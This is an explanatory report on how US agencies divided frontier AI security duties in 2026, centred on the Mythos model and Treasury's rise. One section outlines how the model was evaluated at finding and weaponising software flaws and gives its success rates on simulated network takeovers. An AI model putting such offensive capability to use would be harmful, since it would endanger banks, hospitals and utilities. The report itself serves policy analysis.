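# How the US government divides responsibility for AI security, and why the lead role shifts

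## What has to be allocated, and who held it before 2026

Several White House offices, at least six departments and the intelligence agencies share responsibility for the security of frontier AI in the United States. (Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time.) Which of them has the lead role, meaning the main responsibility for a task, depends partly on law and partly on whom the president trusts. The lead changed several times between April and November 2026.

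Almost nobody had expected the Treasury Department to come first. Horizon, which places technical and policy specialists in federal offices, published the guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* in June 2026. According to the guide, Treasury had almost no part in AI policy six months earlier. By June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among the administration's most active voices on AI, and a presidential order had given the department two large new tasks.

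For now, Jay Clayton coordinates both AI and cybersecurity policy while overseeing the US intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence (DNI). He became DNI in August, and in October President Trump also made him "AI czar", an informal title for an official the president asks to coordinate AI policy across agencies. In late November he became acting national cyber director as well (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*). A senior official told Sabin (2026, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*) that Clayton plans to hold the cyber post only until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer.

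In January 2026, neither Treasury nor the DNI was the obvious candidate to lead on AI security. Other bodies had tested the models, written the standards and defended the networks. What that work involved and who did it help explain why the lead went where it did.

### The jobs

"AI security" covers two different risks. One is that someone will steal or tamper with an AI system. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, defines AI security in this sense, in terms of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems themselves. The other risk is that someone will use an AI system to attack something else. Most of Executive Order 14409 (EO 14409), the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on June 2, deals with that. Together, these two risks leave the government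 with six jobs.

- Testing models for dangerous capabilities. By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that developers had not yet released, according to Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*.
- Protecting infrastructure that private firms and local bodies run. Under EO 14409 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, in some cases including frontier models.
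- Securing the government's own systems. After the order, CISA issued a directive that gives civilian agencies three days to deal with the highest-risk software flaws.
- Guarding model weights and chips from theft. Weights are the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs, so whoever copies them has the model. Under NSPM-11 several agencies, working through a center at the National Security Agency (NSA), are to help willing companies vet staff and harden data centers. They are also to help against malicious distillation, in which a rival queries a model systematically and trains a copy on its answers.
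- Controlling foreign access. In June 2026 Commerce used export controls, until then mostly a tool for chips and chipmaking equipment, to restrict foreign access to a frontier model from the developer Anthropic.
- Coordinating all of this. The most recent attempt is the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force under Clayton that Trump announced on October 4. Its purpose, in the words of Duster (2026), in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, is to "coordinate government engagement with artificial intelligence".

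These jobs require different resources. Testing requires scientists and, for the most sensitive capabilities, classified facilities. Protecting a bank's software requires a working relationship with the bank. Export control requires a statute and a licensing office. No agency has all of these, so some division of labor would exist under any president.

The jobs also overlap. For example, an evaluation might find that a new model can break into widely used banking software. That finding is a test result, a warning to the financial sector, a reason to patch federal networks and possibly a reason to keep the model away from foreign users. Four departments could each reasonably claim to lead the response.

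The list is also slanted toward hacking, because it reflects a year in which that was the capability causing alarm. A scare about biology would bring in other offices, as Horizon points out. The Biden administration's 2023 order covered biological and chemical weapons at much greater length.

### The offices and the departments

Two main kinds of bodies share these jobs. The first is the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that work directly for the president. These offices are small and closely involved in the president's decisions, but most have few legal powers over anyone outside the government. Their influence comes from drafting what the president signs, calling departments to meetings, and having access to the president. Horizon describes power there as "somewhat informal" and quick to shift.

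Congress gives departments statutes to administer, budgets to spend and large permanent staffs, which White House offices lack. A White House office that wants to compel a company to do something therefore usually has to act through a department. Departments lack those offices' easy access to the president, and a secretary who wants a say in AI policy has to win it.

In the Executive Office, the chief of staff controls much of the access to the president. Susie Wiles held the post during the events of spring and early summer. Stephen Miller held it by November, according to *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which has a few dozen staff, advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates policy across agencies. Sean Cairncross led it until November.

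The Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, advises on science and helps review much of the AI work. The National Security Council is the president's in-house body for security policy. Marco Rubio, who is also secretary of state, runs it as national security adviser. The Office of Management and Budget has somewhat stronger powers than the others because it oversees what agencies spend and sets rules for how they use technology. The National Economic Council handles economic policy, including the effort to override state AI laws. Vice President JD Vance's office has no formal task in either June directive, though Vance took part in early talks with technology executives.

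Treasury is the sector risk management agency for finance, which means it is responsible for helping to protect that part of the country's infrastructure. A Treasury office shares threat information with banks and coordinates the response to incidents. Before 2026, Treasury was involved in AI security mainly through this role.

Commerce's role is split between two units that have little to do with each other. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and contains CAISI, which tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls.

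The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War. It collects signals intelligence, protects classified and military networks, and is among the government agencies with the most technical cyber talent. Its director also commands US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and advises operators in 16 infrastructure sectors. It can issue orders that civilian agencies must obey, but it lost about a third of its staff in the year to June 2026 and still had no Senate-confirmed head as of late November.

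The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories. Some of them own the supercomputers and classified facilities that the most sensitive testing would need, and three design nuclear weapons. The DNI's office is outside both the White House and the departments. Under NSPM-11, the DNI has the lead on collecting and analyzing intelligence about foreign AI.

A few other agencies have supporting roles. The State Department deals with allies, the FBI investigates AI-assisted hacking, the Justice Department prosecutes it, and the Office of Personnel Management recruits the specialists that other agencies are short of.

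### What it means to lead

People who say that an agency "leads" on AI security can mean at least four things. The agency's staff may draft the order that sets out what everyone else must do. Its head may have the legal power to bind a company or another agency. It may chair the interagency process, the round of meetings, drafts and clearances through which White House offices and departments agree on a policy. Or its head may be the person whom the president and the companies call when something goes wrong.

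In June 2026 different officials held these roles at the same time. ONCD had reportedly led much of the drafting of EO 14409, so the cyber director had the best claim to have written the policy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held the legal power that mattered that month, and he signed the letter that imposed export controls on Anthropic. But Bessent was Amazon's point of contact when it had concerns about safety issues at Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, even though he does not directly oversee AI testing.

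The chair was the least settled of the four. EO 14409 created no council. Cairncross and Chris Fall, the head of CAISI, were both holding technical meetings in Washington, while Lutnick led talks on access to advanced models on the sidelines of the G7 summit. Wiles does not fit neatly into any of the four descriptions. She was receptive to Bessent's worries about the financial sector and helped reopen communication with Anthropic, which may have mattered as much as any of the formal roles.

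Some of this account is better supported than the rest. The text of the order is public, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model. The accounts of who drafted what, and who had influence with whom, come from press reports that rely heavily on unnamed officials, some of whom had taken sides in the disputes they described.

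The distinction also applies to the news from November. Clayton's three posts make one person responsible for a great deal of coordination, but nothing in the reports of the appointment suggests that Commerce's authority over export controls or CISA's power to issue directives were transferred too.

### The Biden order and what replaced it

The arrangement before 2025 was tidier, at least on paper. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110), the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It directed more than 50 federal entities to carry out more than 100 actions, including 27 safety and security requirements, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024).

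Commerce or one of its units leads or co-leads nine of the 27 listed, more than any other department. Homeland Security has six, two of them shared with Defense. Treasury is named once, with the task of publishing a report on how financial institutions should manage AI-specific cybersecurity risks.

Commerce's share included the legally binding parts. The department was to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government make demands of industry for national defense, to require reports from companies developing the most capable models. These companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and how the models had performed in adversarial testing. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were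 mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

Under a separate emergency-powers law, Commerce was to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking. NIST, which is part of Commerce, was to write the testing guidelines. One department therefore had the testing standards, information about how companies protected their model weights, and the beginnings of a control on foreign access.

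EO 14110 created a White House AI Council chaired by the president's deputy chief of staff for policy, then Bruce Reed, who also spoke for the order in public, as MeriTalk reported. The council had 28 named members, including the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The treasury secretary, the director of national intelligence and the national cyber director were also members, but none of them had a special role.

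Biden's 2023 order counted automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws among the capabilities that made a model dangerous. It also had Defense and Homeland Security, which already defended networks, run pilot projects using AI to find and fix flaws in government software. These pilots were a small precursor to the clearinghouse that Treasury received in 2026 to coordinate finding, checking and patching such flaws with AI.

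The arrangement never faced a real emergency, so it is hard to say whether it would have coped with one. Researchers whom Harris and Jaikaran cite estimated that the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold was above any model trained up to then. The order also lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, the first day of the new term, and the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a letter to the Speaker of the House, confirms the revocation. This ended both the council and the instruction to Commerce to demand reports. The statutes behind those reports, the Defense Production Act and the export-control laws, remained in force for Commerce to use later.

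Three days after the revocation, Executive Order 14179 gave a group of presidential advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan. The plan came out on July 23, 2025, signed by science adviser Michael Kratsios, special adviser for AI and crypto David Sacks, and national security adviser Marco Rubio. It contained around ninety policy recommendations in three groups, according to O'Melveny's *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Issues Executive Orders* (2025). Recommendations leave departments far more discretion than deadlines do, and there was no council to check whether departments followed them.

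Responsibility for testing AI models was unsettled in 2025. Commerce's testing unit, originally the AI Safety Institute, lost its first director soon after the inauguration and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. It continued to test models, but only with the developers' consent. In mid-2025, Kratsios suggested that Energy, Defense or the intelligence agencies could take over the evaluation of chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

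By early May 2026 Sacks had left the adviser's post and was co-chairing an outside advisory council. His departure left the White House with no obvious person to coordinate its many officials with an interest in AI security. At about the same time, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials and banks with its ability to find and exploit software flaws.

| Date | Most prominent | Sense of "lead" | Occasion |
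|---|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Commerce; the deputy chief of staff for policy | Legal power; chairing | EO 14110 |
| January 20, 2025 | No designated lead | None | Revocation of EO 14110 |
| January 23, 2025 | Sacks, Kratsios and the national security adviser | Writing the policy | Executive Order 14179 |
| April 2026 | Treasury Secretary Bessent | Being the one called | Announcement of Mythos |
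| June 2, 2026 | Treasury; ONCD, as reported | Chairing the clearinghouse; writing the policy | EO 14409 |
| Later in June 2026 | Commerce Secretary Lutnick | Legal power | Export controls on Anthropic |
| October 4, 2026 | DNI Clayton | Chairing | Super Intelligence Force |
| Late November 2026 | DNI Clayton, also acting national cyber director | Chairing, for AI and cybersecurity | Departure of Cairncross |

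## How the Mythos model brought Treasury into AI security

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. That day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of several of the largest US banks at Treasury's headquarters to warn them about it. Treasury was an odd place for the government's response to start, because Mythos posed a hacking risk and the government already had the NSA, CISA and a national cyber director to deal with those.

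### What Mythos could do

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's hacking skill as a by-product of general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic did not train Mythos specifically to hack. To test it, the researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed at a flaw and ran the program to check. It then either reported that it had found no bug or described the bug and included a working demonstration. A second copy of the model checked whether the bug was real and worth attention.

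Mythos used this method to find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would let an attacker crash machines remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total.

Mythos improved even more at turning flaws into working attacks, which is usually harder than finding them. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos in the evening for a way to run their own code on a remote machine, and had a complete exploit by morning.

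The UK government's AI Security Institute was more guarded. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos also finished a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network, which the institute thinks would take a person 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos would get into a well-defended system, as a large bank's should be. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version tested in May finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts.

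Anthropic kept Mythos off the market. It gave access to 11 launch partners, of which JPMorgan Chase was the only bank, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic wanted the flaws fixed before other developers had similar models. But at the announcement, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos had found, and by early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched its capabilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

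### April and May 2026

Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before its release, according to a source in a Reuters report that RTÉ published as *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*. About a week before the release, Vance and Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two cybersecurity companies. They asked how secure the models were and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to a CNBC report cited in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026).

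Accounts of Vance's calls differ slightly, possibly because there were two. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* describes an April call that included Elon Musk and followed a White House briefing on Mythos.

The April 7 bank meeting was arranged at short notice, while many of the executives were in Washington for an industry gathering. The chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, but Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not. Regulators class every invited bank as systemically important, meaning its stability matters to the whole financial system. Unnamed people familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg (*Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*, 2026) that Bessent and Powell wanted to be sure the banks knew of the risk and were defending their systems. Some of these people took Powell's presence as a sign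 that the worry was about the financial system and unrelated to the administration's fight with Anthropic.

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic probably helped Treasury. The department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for "all lawful uses". As a result, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, was in court against the company whose Mythos model had caused the alarm.

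Treasury had no such quarrel and was one of the agencies that wanted access to Mythos. On April 17, Bessent and Wiles met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at the White House. According to sources cited in Axios's *Scoop* (2026), both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from how other departments would deal with the model.

Bessent later told Fox News that the bank meeting was "less dramatic" than it had seemed, though he called Mythos a "step change". The work that followed was mostly patching. Quartz (2026) reported that by May 12 Mythos had found several hundred to thousands of weaknesses in banks' systems, most of them of low to moderate severity, and that the large banks were sharing their findings with smaller banks without access to the model. On May 14 Bessent said that Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks on their repairs and would move on to regional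 and community banks.

### Why the alarm reached Treasury

Treasury already had a duty to banks before Mythos. A 2024 presidential memorandum, NSM-22, designates the department as the sector risk management agency for finance. This role includes serving as a "coordination hub" between government and industry on security, according to CISA's *Financial Services Sector Government Coordinating Council Charter* (2025). The U.S. Treasury's *Roles and Responsibilities of the Sector Risk Management Agency* lists the assistant secretary for financial institutions as accountable for this work.

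Coordinating is a weak power because it does not let Treasury order a bank to repair its software. The Fed has examiners inside the banks and can pressure them, which is another reason Powell's presence mattered.

Treasury already had contacts in the financial industry, so Bessent could warn it without first building anything new. The U.S. Treasury's *Financial Services Sector Risk Management Plan* explains that Treasury wrote the plan with a standing council of financial firms and that a committee of financial regulators reviewed it. The largest US banks can also join a Cyber Command information-sharing program if they sign a nondisclosure agreement, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Project Fortress Brochure* (2024).

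Financial institutions also warned Treasury that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure exposed, including the Federal Reserve's payment systems, and this helped persuade Bessent to take a more active part in AI policy. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) bases this account on unnamed sources. The best known of these systems is Fedwire, which moves money between institutions that hold accounts at the Fed. In the first quarter of 2026 it carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion, an average of more than $5 million each. Treasury also uses Fedwire to send money. Private alternatives could not carry all the traffic if it went down.

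Economists had studied how such a failure might spread. A bank that can receive payments but cannot send them holds money that other banks are counting on. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) modeled an attack disabling any one of the five most active US banks and estimated that it would affect 38% of the payment network on average. The damage grows if other banks become afraid and hold on to their cash.

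Kotidis (2023) studied a real attack with milder effects, a multiday cyberattack on a technology company that supplied core services to several banks. The company took its systems offline, so its customers lost their usual connection to Fedwire and had to switch to slower, more manual methods. Banks that did not use the company could make payments as normal.

Mueller describes fear of an outage but no known breach or flaw in Fedwire. Bloomberg pointed out that none of Anthropic's published examples involved a financial institution. The closest was a browser attack that let a malicious website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. The threat to financial stability was inferred from the model's ability to break software. That inference was reasonable, but banks and financial officials were the people most likely to make it.

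### How the role spread beyond finance

By mid-May Bessent was discussing AI with China. During Trump's visit to Beijing, Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state actors. He also said the US government was consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). China's foreign ministry confirmed on May 19 that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI, but did not say what the talks would cover.

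MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call the Mythos announcement the turning point for reviving US-China talks on AI. They write that the previous round, in Geneva in May 2024, dealt with military uses of AI, and that White House and State Department officials led the US team. Two years later, the stated worry was hackers, and the treasury secretary spoke for the US.

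The change of topic is only part of the reason. According to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Bessent was already handling economic negotiations with China, to which AI was added, and he listed the AI talks, trade and investment as the summit's three main achievements.

*Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing unnamed officials, that Bessent had an "outsize role" in creating what became EO 14409, and that this annoyed the national cyber director. The order gave Treasury tasks well beyond banking, including the clearinghouse. In June a source told Axios that operators of critical infrastructure in general trusted Bessent as "a sober actor". In a speech that month, Bessent called himself "one of the point people on our AI policy".

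Bessent could speak for the government on AI and convene people, but he did not control licenses for chip sales. When asked in May about reports that the government had cleared Chinese companies to buy advanced Nvidia chips, he said he knew nothing of the approvals and that such decisions belonged to Commerce.

Bessent kept his role in the China talks after Treasury stopped leading on AI security. On September 20 he led talks in New York with Vice-Premier He Lifeng that dealt heavily with AI, and the US proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other about AI safety problems. Five days later Trump ruled him out as AI czar, saying he was doing too good a job at Treasury to move, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026).

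### What theories of agenda-setting predict

Political scientists have long asked why officials suddenly take up a problem that specialists have known about for years. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described three mostly independent "streams": problems competing for officials' attention; proposals that specialists have worked on, often for years; and politics, which includes elections, the public mood and changes of personnel. A "policy window" opens when a new problem or a political change creates an opportunity to advance a proposal. A "policy entrepreneur", someone willing to put time and reputation into the matter, then has to join the streams before the window closes.

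If Kingdon is right, the worry and the remedies should predate the crisis, and someone should be visibly pushing for action. Mythos fits this pattern, and Bessent was the one pushing. Dimon said in May that cyber had been JPMorgan's biggest risk "for years", according to Fortune (2026). Banks had worked with Treasury and the Fed for years on other ways to move money if the main system failed. Biden's 2023 order had already set up the pilots that used AI to find software flaws.

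But Kingdon's account explains why something happened in April better than why it happened at Treasury. It would fit just as well if the national cyber director had pushed for action and taken the lead.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones address that question more directly in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). In their theory, an issue has an "image", which is how people commonly understand it, and a "venue", which is the institution with authority over it. Each supports the other, sometimes for decades. When the image changes, other institutions can claim the issue, and people who are losing in one venue look for a better one. Their best-known case is civilian nuclear power. While Americans saw it as progress and cheap energy, the Atomic Energy Commission and a single joint committee of Congress controlled it. As the public came to see it as dangerous, other committees,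 the courts and state regulators began to exercise authority over it.

If this explanation is right, responsibility for Mythos would shift toward Treasury once officials stopped seeing frontier AI mainly as an industry to promote and began to see it as a threat to the financial system. The timing fits that prediction. In February 2025 Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and fourteen months later he was questioning chief executives about cyberattacks.

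Anthropic's conduct also fits what Baumgartner and Jones call venue shopping. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company, while Treasury and the chief of staff were willing to talk. One unnamed US official complained to Axios that Anthropic was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government", but that description comes from a critic of the company.

The theory fits what came next less well. Baumgartner and Jones expect a burst of change to end in a lasting new arrangement, but Commerce had overtaken Treasury by mid-June. The burst may not have been over. Their evidence also covers decades, so a few months may be too short to test the theory.

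In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests greater harm to come, with the harm concentrated on a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. He argues that such events change policy most where an organized community is ready to use them.

Mythos meets most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, even though nobody had yet used it to attack a bank. It doesn't meet the requirement that officials and the public learn of the event at the same time, because officials and some companies had advance notice. In Birkland's theory, a public surprise gives outsiders a chance to influence the response because nobody has had time to settle on an official line. In April, insiders had time to prepare, and the first response was a private meeting between the government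 and the biggest banks. His point about organization also fits this case well, since JPMorgan had Mythos from the first day, Treasury began with 11 large banks, and community banks got the findings second-hand.

### Does the type of capability choose the agency?

According to Horizon, the agencies that led in June did so because frontier models had transformed cybersecurity in particular. This does not fully explain Treasury's role. A hacking capability should have put the cyber agencies first, and for a time it seems to have done so. The White House chose Cairncross to lead its response to Mythos, according to *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a Wall Street Journal article reposted by Sarkariforms.

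The same software flaws exposed hospitals and water utilities, so the danger to banks does not explain Treasury's prominence either. EO 14409 mentions rural hospitals and local utilities along with community banks. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is the sector risk management agency for health care, and the Environmental Protection Agency has that role for water. Both formally had the same duty as Treasury, but neither became prominent.

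Unlike them, Treasury dealt with an industry dominated by a few firms whose chiefs could meet in one room, and the way trouble at one firm spreads widely was well studied. Its secretary also wanted a larger role. The type of capability seems to determine which agencies are eligible to lead. Among those, the lead went to the one that could describe the danger as national, reach the people affected within a day, and get a hearing at the White House. One case cannot show how much each of these factors mattered.

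### A biological Mythos

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, expects AI to have far-reaching effects in biology and a "Mythos moment" to come there soon, according to Horizon. If, for example, a developer found that its new model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, several agencies would have an existing reason to act.

| What the government would need to do | Who would have a claim | Existing duty or resource |
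|---|---|---|
| Test the model | CAISI; Energy's national laboratories | CAISI's mandate covers biology; the weapons laboratories have classified facilities and expertise in biological weapons |
| Prepare for an outbreak | HHS | Leads the federal medical and public health response |
| Secure dangerous pathogens | HHS and Agriculture | Jointly regulate the laboratories that hold them |
| Protect crops and livestock | Agriculture | Responds to animal and plant disease |
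| Investigate a suspected plot | FBI | Investigates biological terrorism |
| Keep materials from foreign buyers | Commerce | Licenses exports of listed pathogens and some laboratory equipment |
| Protect troops | Defense | Runs military biodefense |

HHS looks like the nearest equivalent to Treasury, but its main contacts are hospitals, drug makers and state health departments. AI developers and the firms that make DNA to order would be best placed to stop an attack early, and HHS has no relationship with them like the one Treasury has with large banks. A vaccine for a new virus would also take months at best, so officials would put more effort into restricting the model and the materials, which would favor Commerce.

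For the same model and test results, the choice of lead agency would depend heavily on the policy image, Baumgartner and Jones's term for how people understand and discuss an issue. If officials talked about a possible pandemic, HHS would have the strongest case. Talk of a weapon would favor Defense, the FBI and Energy, and talk of a threat to cattle would bring in Agriculture.

When biology is a leading worry and there is no emergency, HHS would not necessarily take the lead, even though it is the obvious department. Biden's 2023 order gives some evidence of this. It directed Homeland Security to study how AI might help people make biological and other unconventional weapons, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy to write the rules for screening DNA orders. HHS had a supporting role in both.

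Many specialists doubt that such a moment is near. A hacking model can find a flaw, test its attack and try again within minutes, entirely in software. Making a pathogen requires laboratory work, which is slow and can fail for reasons that no text explains, so a better model may not suddenly make attackers much more capable. Horizon considers these objections very reasonable and uses biology mainly to illustrate how the agencies involved could change.

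If the doubters are right, alarm would build over a series of disputed test results, with no single day like April 7. Such a series would fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly, and no secretary would have an obvious day to summon industry leaders. CAISI and the national laboratories, which would be producing the results, would have more time to establish themselves before another department stepped in.

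## How presidential directives divide the work

In April and May, Bessent's part in AI security rested on meetings and phone calls. On June 2, Trump put some of it in writing by signing EO 14409, after postponing the signing the month before, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). NSPM-11 followed three days later. Together, the two directives assign more than twenty tasks. Their wording settles much of who can do what, though less than the word "order" suggests.

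### What a president can do alone

A president can use an executive order or a presidential memorandum to tell executive branch agencies what to work on, set deadlines and name a lead. The label makes little legal difference. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2000 that a presidential directive binds agencies whatever form it takes. The bigger practical difference is that a national security memorandum can stay partly or wholly classified. NSPM-11, for example, provides for a classified annex.

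A president cannot use an order to create legal power over people outside the government. The standard case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman, facing a steel strike during the Korean War, ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. Courts have since relied heavily on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote that a president's power is strongest where Congress has authorized the action, doubtful where Congress is silent, and weakest where the action conflicts with what Congress wants.

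EO 14409 cites only "the Constitution and the laws" as its basis, without naming a particular statute. That is enough authority to tell the NSA to build a test, which is internal management. Requiring a company to get a license before releasing a model would need a statute, and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that courts would immediately have blocked any attempt to impose that requirement without one.

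Funding also limits presidential directives, because the government can spend only what Congress has appropriated. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit more. Both June directives therefore apply "subject to the availability of appropriations". EO 14409 gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 30 days to find out whether any existing grant program had money available for people developing AI tools that detect software flaws. Trump could not create such a grant himself. The Congressional Research Service notes that Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the 2027 fiscal year. The only cost that EO 14409 assigns is that of its own publication, which the Defense Department pays.

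Whether a president can move a job from one department to another depends on whom Congress gave it to. The Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president, so Biden could choose Commerce to use them in 2023. By contrast, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 gives the secretary of homeland security the power to issue binding cybersecurity directives to civilian agencies, so Trump could not transfer that power to Treasury by signing an order. Presidents could once submit reorganization plans to Congress under a fast procedure, but that authority lapsed in 1984.

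Lawyers disagree about whether a president can at least tell the secretary how to use such a power. Elena Kagan, in *Presidential Administration* (2001), written before she joined the Supreme Court, read most of these statutes as leaving the president free to direct the decision. Peter Strauss, in *Overseer, or "The Decider"?* (2007), thought the president could supervise but that the decision belonged to the official Congress had named. The dispute matters less day to day because a president can replace a secretary whose decision he or she dislikes.

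The same limit applies to names. The Congressional Research Service notes that Trump's order calling the Defense Department the "Department of War" made that a secondary title, because the primary one is in statute. In September Trump told agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The order contained no legal definition and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft one, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Congress has already defined artificial intelligence in law, and NSPM-11 uses that definition.

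### What a statute adds

Because Congress created ONCD, the White House cannot abolish it on its own, and its director's role is set in law. President Obama had a cybersecurity coordinator on the National Security Council staff, but the post existed at the president's discretion. In 2018 John Bolton, then national security adviser, abolished it without needing a vote in Congress. Congress responded by creating a national cyber director in the defense authorization act for 2021. The director needs Senate confirmation, is by law the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy, and reviews whether agencies' budget proposals fit the national cyber strategy.

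The statute expressly leaves other agency heads' authority and operational responsibilities unchanged, and it bars the director from directing military or intelligence operations. A president cannot abolish the office by order, but can ignore the director's advice, give important assignments to others, or have someone with another job fill the post temporarily.

CAISI has less protection because Commerce created and renamed it without legislation. Congress would probably have to assign CAISI a particular job for it to keep that job across administrations.

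### The drafting verbs

The word "shall" marks the official who has to act. No company or citizen can sue to enforce these instructions, even though they read like a statute, because both directives disclaim any right "enforceable at law or in equity". An official who misses a deadline answers to the president and the chief of staff.

When a directive tells a secretary to act "through" an official, it assigns the work to that official's part of the department. In EO 14409, the defense secretary acts through the director of the NSA, and the homeland security secretary acts through the director of CISA. The secretary remains formally responsible, but the subordinate does the work and usually goes to the meetings. In the section on frontier models, Commerce acts through the director of NIST, so its part can involve CAISI but not the bureau that handles export controls.

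The oddest use of "through" involves the White House chief of staff, Wiles, whom agencies must consult on the frontier model tasks "through the National Cyber Director", Cairncross. This could have strengthened Cairncross, because he would be speaking for Wiles. It could also be read as a slight, because elsewhere in the order agencies consult him in his own right.

"In consultation with" and "in coordination with" are less definite, because no general law defines them. A consulted agency can usually expect to see a draft and send comments, which the lead may reject. Coordination normally goes further. Staff try to agree on the text together, and an agency that objects can delay it while the dispute goes to more senior officials. Neither phrase gives an agency a veto. Drafters who want to give one write "with the concurrence of", which appears in neither directive. Adding "as appropriate"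 weakens any of these phrases by letting the lead decide whom to involve.

How agencies work together in practice can differ greatly from the verb a directive uses. If a directive tells the lead agency to "consult" another agency, but the lead cannot do the work without that agency's classified computers, the consultation will be more than a formality.

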